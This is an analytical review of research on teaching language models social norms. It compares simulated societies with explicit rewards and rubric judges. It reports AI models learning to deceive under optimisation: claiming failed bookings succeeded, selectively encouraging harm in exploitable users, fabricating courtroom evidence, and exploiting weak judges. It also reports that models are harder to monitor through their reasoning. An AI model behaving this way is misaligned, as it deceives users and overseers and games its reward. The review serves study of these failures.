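*Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* says that running the simulation in advance saves memory, because ordinary RLHF has to keep a reward model loaded while it trains the language model. The paper also reports that Stable Alignment improved in fewer training steps than an open-source version of RLHF, even when measured by the reward model that RLHF was using. The reduction in steps comes from the algorithm, though, since both methods used data from the simulated society.

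MATRIX probably uses most of its computation to generate training data. At the speed that Pang and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, simulating all 12,000 requests one after another would take about 47 days, compared with less than 12 hours for ordinary answers. Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and their 30-billion-parameter model would need more. The developers only need to generate the data once, and the trained model then takes about 6 seconds to answer.

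### Hidden human labour

Methods marked "None new" in the table still relied on earlier human work. Stable Alignment and MATRIX both took their questions from Anthropic's RLHF dataset, which crowdworkers had created by talking to a model. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts used in Constitutional AI, and a model produced the other 140,335.

Simulated agents also bring norms from their own training. OpenAI had used human feedback to train the models that played most of the agents in Stable Alignment, so the simulated society might have only passed on the judgments of OpenAI's raters. When Liu and colleagues used only agents trained without a reward model, such as text-davinci-002, they got much the same results with two base models on three tests.

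| Model trained on the society's data | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, default agents | 7.35 | 8.21 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-1, agents without a reward model | 7.31 | 8.22 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2, default agents | 7.42 | 8.34 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-2, agents without a reward model | 7.40 | 8.33 | 0.54 |

However, agents trained without a reward model can still have learned from human feedback. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was trained on answers that people had written and on model answers that people had given the top rating. Human judgment therefore still shaped these agents, through supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. A stricter test would populate the simulated society with models trained only on ordinary text.

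Liu and colleagues ran simulations with models that lacked alignment training, and found that increasing model size from 6.8 billion to 175 billion parameters made no significant difference to how well the simulated society did. They consider this encouraging for the use of small models. It also suggests that developers can't make up for missing alignment training by using bigger agents.

A reward formula doesn't require judgments from another source, but somebody has to build an environment where it can be computed. Tennant and colleagues state that their method could in theory apply wherever a payoff matrix captures the morally relevant choices. Game theorists supplied the matrix for the Prisoner's Dilemma decades ago, but for the fake sick-day text, a designer would have to assign and justify numerical values for deceiving a friend and disappointing the user.

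Each preference label takes about the same amount of work, whatever it is about. An environment takes a lot of work to build and almost none to reuse, but each new kind of situation needs a new one. If a comparison takes one minute, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons took about 23,000 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work. That is enough time to build nearly 300 environments at two weeks each. No one knows whether 300 environments could cover as many norms as those comparisons, but I doubt that their payoffs could capture most of what the raters were judging.

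An explicit reward can also require helper models. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) extends the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by rewarding the model's reasoning instead of its moves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the reasoning from 0 to 4 on criteria such as consistency with duty-based ethics, and half of that score is added to the game's points. Nobody checked Claude's scores against human moral judgments. The original penalty needs no such check, because a few lines of code can detect whether a player defected.

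### The quality of simulated people

If simulated people don't react as real people would, adding more of them only produces more misleading data. A common shortcut is to have one model write every side of a conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this with conversations between separate agents that each knew only their own goals and secrets. A third version kept the agents separate but let them see each other's private information.

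In a task about haggling over second-hand goods, the single author's characters reached a deal 94 per cent of the time, while the separate agents did so 30 per cent of the time. In another task, two strangers at a party try to find a mutual friend. The single author could see both lists of friends, and one of its characters mentioned the right name 13 per cent of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39 per cent for separate agents.

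Seeing private information explains the friend-finding result but not all of the haggling result. Separate agents that could see each other's private information found the friend about as well as a single model writing both sides, but they were significantly worse at haggling. The single model apparently also makes the characters too agreeable.

Models trained on such conversations pick up these habits. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations written by a single author, then had it play separate agents. Its conversations became more natural, and it reached deals 93 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent, which the researchers attribute mostly to agreeableness rather than skill. It barely improved at finding mutual friends, because it had learned to guess a name early, which works only for an author who already knows the answer. The lack of refusals is a bigger problem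 for teaching norms, because walking away from an unfair offer is a sanction, and a learner trained on these scripts would have few examples of it.

Zhou and colleagues cite MATRIX as an example of this all-knowing approach. The criticism is only partly fair, because MATRIX's modulator hides some events from each character. However, one model plays all the characters, so they may still share its agreeableness.

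Simulated people can also respond to sanctions differently from real people. People tend to trust someone more after seeing that person punish selfishness. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated agents did the same only when their set-up made them think explicitly about their partner. Otherwise they trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. In a society of agents without that set-up, enforcing a norm would not improve anyone's reputation, and a learner could get a false picture of why people enforce norms.

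### Training the simulator

Researchers have recently begun to measure this gap for simulated users, which talk to an AI assistant during its training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that on the same test, a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded with 63.6 per cent of real users, but with 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of users played by leading commercial models. Those models have learned to be helpful and explicit, which makes them unusually easy for an assistant to serve.

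Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in the same way except for the simulated user. Assistants trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages did better than those trained with a model told to play a user. Giving the role-playing model a persona helped but didn't close the gap, and making it larger didn't help at all.

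MIMESIS illustrates how much human data and computation a realistic simulator can take. Phan and colleagues first trained models to predict what a person would write next, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. This took 32 A100s about 4.8 days, roughly 46 times the chip-hours of Stable Alignment's training. They then used 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. That stage took only 45 minutes on eight A100s, but the data would be hard to replace, since ordinary chat logs don't record what users think.

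GPT-5.6 searched these conversations for difficult behaviour and grouped its findings into 13 types. The most common, with 285 cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included changing the requirements midway and refusing to answer a clarifying question. A final stage of reinforcement learning on 16 A100s trained the simulator on these behaviours and 23 other tasks, with GPT-5.5 judging the results.

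Unstated standards matter for learning norms because an assistant can't learn from a real user's silent annoyance. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, and Phan and colleagues use these thoughts in training. After a conversation, a coaching model reads them and writes notes on how the assistant could have responded better. Training then gives more weight to the words that the assistant would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the notes. The simulated thoughts are only a model's guess at what a person might think.

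The researchers trained assistants with different simulated users, then tested them in eight environments with nine simulators that weren't used in training. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.5 with MIMESIS, and 31.1 with MIMESIS and the coaching notes. All nine test users were simulated, whereas Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants with 283 people. The scores measure success at tasks, so a simulator that makes assistants better at customer service may still misrepresent which conduct people find unacceptable.

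### The missing comparison

No published study appears to train the same model on the same norm with each signal at an equal budget, so the table can't show which signal needs fewer resources to teach a norm. The penalty for betrayal may need so few because explicit rewards are efficient, or because the norm depends on a single earlier move.

The closest experiments don't provide a controlled comparison of simulated social interaction with explicit moral reward. Pang and colleagues trained the same base model with MATRIX and with versions of Constitutional AI, but they don't report equal budgets and didn't train for one defined norm. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* compares two explicit rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes training an open model on human feedback and then in a sandbox that rewards only completing tasks, and in the reverse order. This would usefully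 measure how much of one kind of training it takes to undo the other, but neither kind uses a society of simulated people.

Researchers could compare the two training signals directly, using the norm against betraying a cooperator. One copy of a model would receive a penalty for each betrayal. Another would play only for points, against partners who retaliate or refuse to play again, and the reward for each move would include the points it gains or loses later. Both copies would get the same amount of computation, including what the simulated partners use, and the researchers would record the hours they spent building each set-up. They could then test both copies against partners who cannot retaliate.

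## How each signal holds up under strong optimisation

A fair comparison between a penalty and partners who retaliate would also have to vary the amount of training, because reward hacking becomes more likely the longer a model trains on either signal. If the reward depends on a simulated customer making a purchase, the model can earn it by lying. With a written rule, the model can earn the reward with any answer that fits the wording, including some the rule's author would have hated.

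According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising a model for a reward model's scores beyond a certain point lowers its scores from a more reliable reward model. A training signal can therefore look safe in an experiment that optimises only a little. Published experiments range from a single pass over fixed examples to hundreds of steps in which the model keeps adapting to its judge.

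### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority chose. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

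The models had instructions to stay faithful to the description, biography or article. But the audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't punish a false claim.

The training produced modest gains. With text feedback, the trained models won an average of 53.2 per cent of contests against their untrained versions in sales, 54.0 per cent in elections and 55.0 per cent on social media. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table compares the increases quoted in the paper's abstract with averages over both models and both training methods.

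| Harm | Increase in the abstract | Average increase | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 14.0% | 29.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Populist language in elections | 12.5% | 9.8% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| Invented figures in elections | 22.3% | 25.4% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 16.3% | 22.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Invented figures on social media | 188.6% | 71.1% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

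The abstract's most striking number, 188.6 per cent, is the rise in Qwen's share of posts with invented figures under text feedback, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's share fell from 7.8 per cent to 6.6 with the simpler method and 5.5 with text feedback. These are the only two decreases among the 20 combinations of harm, model and method, and Llama's posts still became more popular both times. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from other runs. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share beside harms from Qwen.

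Lying doesn't seem to have caused much of the competitive success that El and Zou describe as coming at the expense of alignment. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales from the simpler method, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent. The dishonesty looks more like a by-product of learning to write appealing copy, unless GPT-4o missed a lot of exaggeration.

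GPT-4o might have missed some cases because the checks are narrow. The disinformation check looks only for numbers that aren't in the source, so it catches a post that raises a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 but not an invented quotation. Within those limits, GPT-4o was fairly accurate, matching human labels on 88 of 100 messages across the five checks.

The results also depend on the audience, whose members were originally characters from a dialogue dataset, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18.0 and 19.3 per cent on average. The use of invented figures in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7 per cent.

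El and Zou also tested the Llama sales model on 38 people, who compared its pitches for 49 products with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent among simulated customers. (The significance test treats the choices as independent, but they aren't, because each person made about 24.) The simulated audience therefore predicted fairly well what would persuade people. But if 2.6 per cent of pitches misrepresented the product, only about one of the 49 would have done so, so the test provides very little evidence about whether people reward deception.

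### Users who reward the wrong thing

El and Zou's training was mild, a single pass over messages the audience had already chosen. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to simulated users, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings before the next round.

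The original model had safety training and behaved well in most conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one task, a user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs down if the assistant mentions it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage violence or drug use when the user wanted encouragement. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

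Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they concede that the feedback in one of them is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because training can produce harmful behaviour even when only a few users are exploitable. In one version of the therapy task, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. A model could score highest by identifying those users and encouraging only them, and the trained model learned to do this. It behaved normally with most users, and its results on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not change.

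A simulated society could have the same problem. If a few of its members reward flattery or cruelty, a learner that can recognise them may learn to behave that way only with them, and average ratings will hardly show it.

### A prosecutor and a trusting juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) began with a simulated social reward and then added an explicit penalty. The setting is a courtroom, based on 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B plays the prosecutor. It gets a list of the evidence and has three rounds to persuade a juror, played by the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that the defendant is guilty. After each round, the juror states a probability of guilt.

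The prosecutor's reward is the juror's final belief minus its starting belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. Wei and colleagues trained the models on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the prosecutors had become very persuasive. The average shift in a stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six, and nearly every game against a stubborn juror came to include at least one. Against a neutral juror, who needs less convincing, the smaller model made at least one fabricated claim in 73 per cent of games.

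In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor first argued from the real evidence, and the juror's belief reached 0.45. In the next round, it cited a confession in one defendant's handwriting and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed.

The juror has little reason to doubt such evidence, because its instructions say that the prosecutor may leave things out but that whatever evidence it reveals "is always true". The instructions also tell a stubborn juror to discount circumstantial points and hold out for decisive proof. A prosecutor with only circumstantial evidence can't satisfy that juror honestly, but it can invent a confession without risk. The model might have learned something quite different if the juror could read the case file or a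 defence lawyer could answer back. The result is therefore strong evidence about rewarding persuasion when nobody can check the claims, but weaker evidence about simulated people in general.

Wei and colleagues also examined which persuasion strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief, using 8,800 games and controlling for the prompt, the model and the strength of the case. They classed 11 of the 42 strategies as misaligned. Some distort the facts, such as fabricating or misrepresenting evidence, and others are coercive, such as dictating what the juror should believe or misstating the burden of proof. Fabrication, misrepresentation and dictating beliefs were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but so were some legitimate ones, including appeals to logic. The reward does not distinguish between legitimate and misaligned strategies, so training favours whichever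 the model finds easiest.

The fabrication carried over to games the models hadn't trained on. When playing a seller trying to arrange a house viewing, or a nutritionist giving advice, the larger model fabricated more than twice as many claims as before.

### Putting a price on misconduct

Wei and colleagues first added definitions of all 42 strategies to the model's prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6 per cent for the smaller model and 14 per cent for the larger one. Fine-tuning on 614 games without misconduct helped more. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the examples, the reductions were 45 and 16 per cent.

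These improvements faded once the models trained on the juror's belief alone, although the ones that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. The instructions were still in the prompt, and the models' reasoning showed that they had registered them. In an assault case from 1849, a prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies, including false claims, and wrote that it would avoid them. It then presented an invented letter, supposedly written a week before the assault but dated only two days before it.

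Next, the researchers changed the reward. A judge model checks each game for the 11 misaligned strategies, and the prosecutor loses 0.3 for each one it uses:

reward = final belief − starting belief + format bonus − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

A misaligned strategy now yields a net gain in reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. A large enough increase still outweighs the penalty, as with the penalty for betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows an invented case with a stubborn juror whose belief starts at 0.1, leaving out the format bonus.

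| What the prosecutor does | Final belief | Shift | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues honestly | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Adds an invented letter | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Adds two invented letters | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Adds two invented letters and dictates the juror's belief | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

One fabricated letter adds 0.25 to the juror's belief, which is less than the penalty for fabrication, so the prosecutor does better by being honest. The judge counts fabricated claims, but the penalty depends only on whether there is at least one, so a second letter doesn't increase it. Two fabrications can therefore benefit the prosecutor even when either one alone would not. This is an inference from the formula, since Wei and colleagues didn't test a penalty for each claim. Such a penalty would total 1.8 for six fabrications, twice the largest possible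 gain.

The training method may weaken the penalty further. Like the negotiation experiment with two copies of Qwen, it compares several attempts at the same case and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If every attempt contains a fabrication, they all lose the same 0.3, so the penalty doesn't affect which ones the method reinforces. A yes-or-no penalty should therefore work best on a model that doesn't yet fabricate every time.

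After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 57 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger one. For models that had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the reductions were 72 and 60 per cent. So the examples did help, as long as the reward didn't work against them. Coercion fell more than distortion, perhaps partly because repeated fabrication incurred no extra penalty.

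The models gained less persuasiveness from training with the penalty. The shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27 and 26 per cent, or by 31 and 49 per cent after GPT-5.4-mini's examples. Without the penalty, and with the ordinary prompt, it had grown by about 76 and 132 per cent. But some of that larger gain came from forged confessions, and losing that part is hardly a defect. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a model trained with examples and the penalty mostly kept to the real evidence in its first two rounds and still raised the juror's belief to 0.82.

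The measured improvement is somewhat uncertain because the same model applied the penalty in training and judged the results. A prosecutor could have learned to break the rules in ways this judge doesn't notice. Human annotators agreed with 95 per cent of the judge's verdicts on 30 games, some of them played by models partway through the penalty training, which makes large-scale evasion less likely. However, the annotators reviewed the judge's verdicts rather than making their own, and none of the games came from the end of training.

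### Knowing a lie from a fact

A penalty might be the wrong remedy if the models don't realise they are inventing things. Wei and colleagues tested this by showing the prosecutors their own fabricated claims and asking whether each was true. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising fabrications. They also did worse when asked while they were playing the prosecutor than when asked separately. Some of the false claims may therefore have been mistakes rather than lies.

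The researchers then trained the models to spot fabrications while continuing to train them for persuasion. The models' detection accuracy became nearly perfect, but they still used almost as many misaligned strategies per game as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misconduct without making the models much better at detecting fabrications. Testing whether a model can identify a violation is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does when the violation increases its reward.

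### Meeting a rubric to the letter

The penalty in the courtroom is a short rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. OpenAI's rule-based rewards work similarly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a rubric is the whole reward. Its questions were about medicine and science rather than social norms, but the method is the same. Each question had its own weighted list of criteria, and a judge decided which ones an answer met.

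Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Of the criteria that the training judge had only recently begun to mark as met, they measured the share on which all three panel members disagreed with it. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't trend upwards. Larger Qwen models exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

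Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, counted points as stated when they were only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. Suppose a rubric for the fake sick-day text asks for a message that "declines without a lie and offers another way to help". A judge that makes these mistakes might accept any polite refusal, and training would then teach the model to leave out the offer to help.

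A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric itself is incomplete. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubrics. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

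| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because criteria rewarding an answer for including something made up 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while only 8.6 per cent went to avoiding errors and other faults. The model's answers nearly tripled in length, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26 to 60 per cent. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be wrong. *MoralReason* gives models a similar incentive to pad their answers, through a bonus for using the vocabulary of an ethical framework.

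The contrast between the two verdicts is probably somewhat exaggerated. The prompt for judging without a rubric told the panel to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. That instruction disfavours the kind of answer the training produced. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and they note that their evidence about the balance of the rubrics is correlational.

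Moral rubrics might do better in one respect, because many moral norms forbid things, and a designer can penalise "contains a falsehood" as easily as reward "mentions side effects". The penalties in the courtroom all enforced prohibitions. But a prohibition covers only what it names, and optimisation may lead a model to a rewarded alternative that nobody thought to forbid.

Researchers are working on several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

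Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped closing at about the point when the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's scores were still rising at the end, so a developer who relied on them would have trained for too long.

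An explicit reward that needs no judge, like the penalty for betrayal, avoids many of these problems because wording doesn't affect it. But the rule can still fail to serve its purpose, as in Defective Coordination, where obeying the norm did harm.

### Critics who rate conduct

A defender of simulated interaction could reply that these audiences were the wrong kind, because customers, voters and jurors reward success. The peers in Stable Alignment rated how well an answer fitted shared values, so they could object to a forged letter even if it won the case.

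The courtroom penalty partly supports this reply, since its judge rates conduct and the prosecutors behaved much better as a result. Williams and colleagues similarly had GPT-4o-mini review each conversation their simulated users had rated and veto the harmful ones, so that the model wouldn't train on them as good examples. In one version, the reviewer's instructions resembled a constitution. In another, it scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded anything above 2.

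The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users were still happier if they never heard about the error, and the reviewer often missed this subtler manipulation. In the therapy and political conversations, the reviewer could recognise most harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them from the borderline cases that got through.

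These reviewers could only remove examples, and the training target was still the users' approval. A stricter test of the reply would make the critics' ratings the whole reward. But a critic that applies a standard of conduct works like a judge with a rubric, and a model can learn to exploit it in the same ways. Smarter critics help but don't remove the risk. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason before grading produce better models than judges that don't. Given enough training, though, even a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

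Stable Alignment was never exposed to this kind of pressure, because its learner trained on a fixed record and couldn't try answers out on the critics. Its good results on adversarial prompts show that the model resists users who attach a bad answer to a question, but they don't show whether its training signal would hold up under strong optimisation. Training on a record may be an advantage, because a model can't discover a critic's weaknesses by experiment if the critic never reads its answers. But the record can't correct the learner's new mistakes, and it already contains any flattery that pleased the original peers.

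Giving the critics more information may help more than giving them better principles. The simulated shoppers who rated a chatbot after learning what they had bought made it more honest, although nobody had asked them to rate honesty. A juror with the case file could reject an invented letter without a list of forbidden strategies. This works for lies about facts that the simulation records, but it wouldn't help with customs the critics have never learned, which language models are still poor at working out from other people's reactions.

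## What can be read and corrected

To correct a norm that a model has learned badly, people first have to find out what it learned. They can read the training signal, test the model's behaviour, or read the reasons the model gives, but these methods don't always lead to the same conclusion. The penalty for betraying a cooperator can be written in one line, but further tests by Tennant and colleagues show that reading it tells people little about what their models learned.

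### What the penalty taught

In the main training runs, "action1" meant cooperating and came first in the payoff table, while "action2" meant defecting. The researchers then tested the trained models with these details changed.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| New names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting | Much the same choices as before |
| Trained names with their meanings swapped | The selfish model looked very moral, and the morally trained models looked worse |
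| New names, with the rows and columns of the payoff table both reversed | The selfish model cooperated about as often as it had previously defected |
| New names and no payoffs, only a mention of a game | Most models still picked one of the two actions more than 80 per cent of the time |

The first result suggests that the models had learned something more general than two action names. But "action3" also had the lower number and came first in the table, so a model could pass this test just by treating it as the new "action1".

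The next two results make that explanation more likely, at least for the selfish model. When the trained names swapped meanings, it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating. When the names were unfamiliar and the whole table was reversed, it chose the action in the place where defection used to be. The payoffs were visible both times, and a model that chose actions by their payoffs would have followed them. But the model wasn't simply picking the second row, because reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

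The prompts without payoffs are the hardest to interpret. When such a prompt mentioned that the other player had chosen "action3" last time, the models trained on the deontological and utilitarian rewards tended to choose it too, and the selfish model tended to choose "action4". Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models may apply their learned values to anything that looks like a game, but concede that a model may have just learned to prefer the lower number. Nothing in these prompts makes "action3" kind or "action4" selfish, so the results can't show that the models were applying a moral norm.

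Training with the two names reversed still produced a selfish model that almost always defected. The reward therefore works under either naming, but the model may tie what it learns to whichever name it trained with. Shuffling the names and the table in every training prompt would probably remove both shortcuts, though reading the reward formula would not show that this was necessary.

### The reasons a model gives

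These models were prompted not to explain their choices, so they gave no reasons that could be checked. Larger models do write out their reasoning, but it can be misleading. In NormGym, the beliefs that models wrote down included many rules that didn't exist. In the courtroom experiment, a prosecutor listed false claims as forbidden and then invented a letter.

Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also reports that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning. A model's explanation of why it followed a norm is therefore worth reading, but it needs checking against what the model does when the situation changes.

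### Inferring rules from behaviour

A learner can also store its norms as explicit rules from the start. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that do this in a simulated orchard with a river that needs cleaning. Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as keeping away from apples in another agent's territory. A newcomer watches them and works out which of 68 candidate rules are in force.

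The newcomer to this orchard infers the rules from the other agents' behavior, without any punishment. It assumes that the others want apples and share a set of norms, so if an agent passes up apples it could easily have taken, a rule may be the reason. The newcomer updates its beliefs with Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior probability of each rule by how likely the observed action would be under that rule, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

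Suppose the newcomer is sure that exactly one of two rules applies, and considers them equally likely. The territory rule forbids taking apples from another agent's land, and the conservation rule forbids taking the last apples in a patch. With invented probabilities, three observations might change its belief like this:

| What another agent does | Probability under the territory rule | Probability under the conservation rule | Belief in the territory rule afterwards |
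|---|---|---|---|
| Walks past a full tree on a neighbour's land | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Does so again | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Takes an apple from that tree | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The first update is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. The last observation undoes most of what the newcomer had concluded, even though nobody reacted to the theft. Language models in NormGym mostly failed to learn from unpunished behaviour like this.

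In the real system, the newcomer gets the probabilities by planning. It works out the expected value Q of each action if a rule is in force, including the penalty for breaking the rule, and treats the probability of the action as proportional to e^Q. The 68 rules have 2⁶⁸ possible combinations, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan update the probability of each rule separately instead of comparing every combination.

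The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. On average it found 83 per cent of the five real norms, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real, or about four out of roughly 13. It also accepted more false rules as it observed more. After 75 steps, 47 per cent of its accepted rules were real, but it had found only a quarter of the norms.

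Some of these errors arise because the learner updates each rule separately. Suppose the actual rule is that cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted, and the learner also considers a candidate rule with a threshold of 40 per cent. A cleaner starting work at 45 per cent is equally strong evidence for both rules. If each rule starts at a probability of 10 per cent and makes the cleaning four times as likely as it would be without a rule, four such observations raise both to about 97 per cent, above the 95 per cent threshold for acceptance. A learner that considered the rules together could recognise that one of them is enough to explain all four observations.

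A near-duplicate like this does little harm, but other errors could do more. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and newcomers concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. An agent that believed this would stand still just when the river most needed cleaning. Newcomers also tended to miss a real norm that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. The farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so it looked as if no such rule existed.

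A person can read the 13 rules and cross out the silly ones, which is impossible with a model's weights. But the designers wrote the 68 candidate rules, and the newcomer can't discover a norm that isn't among them.

### Turning preferences back into principles

Preference data has no list of candidates, only choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the choices to a short list of principles that would explain them:

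1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data, choosing an answer in every pair or marking the principle as irrelevant.
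5. The algorithm drops principles that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to less than 10 per cent of the data, and ranks the rest by right choices minus wrong ones.

The test of the list is whether a model that reads it can reproduce choices that weren't used to write it. On ordinary data this reveals little, because GPT-4o already agreed with most raters without a list. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a list and 66 per cent with a list drawn from 65 comparisons. With 324 comparisons, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent.

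These are large improvements, but a judge that did the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice would have matched about 73 and 66 per cent. The lists recovered much, but not all, of the reversed preference. Their advantage is that people can read them. How well they work also depends on the model that applies them, since GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

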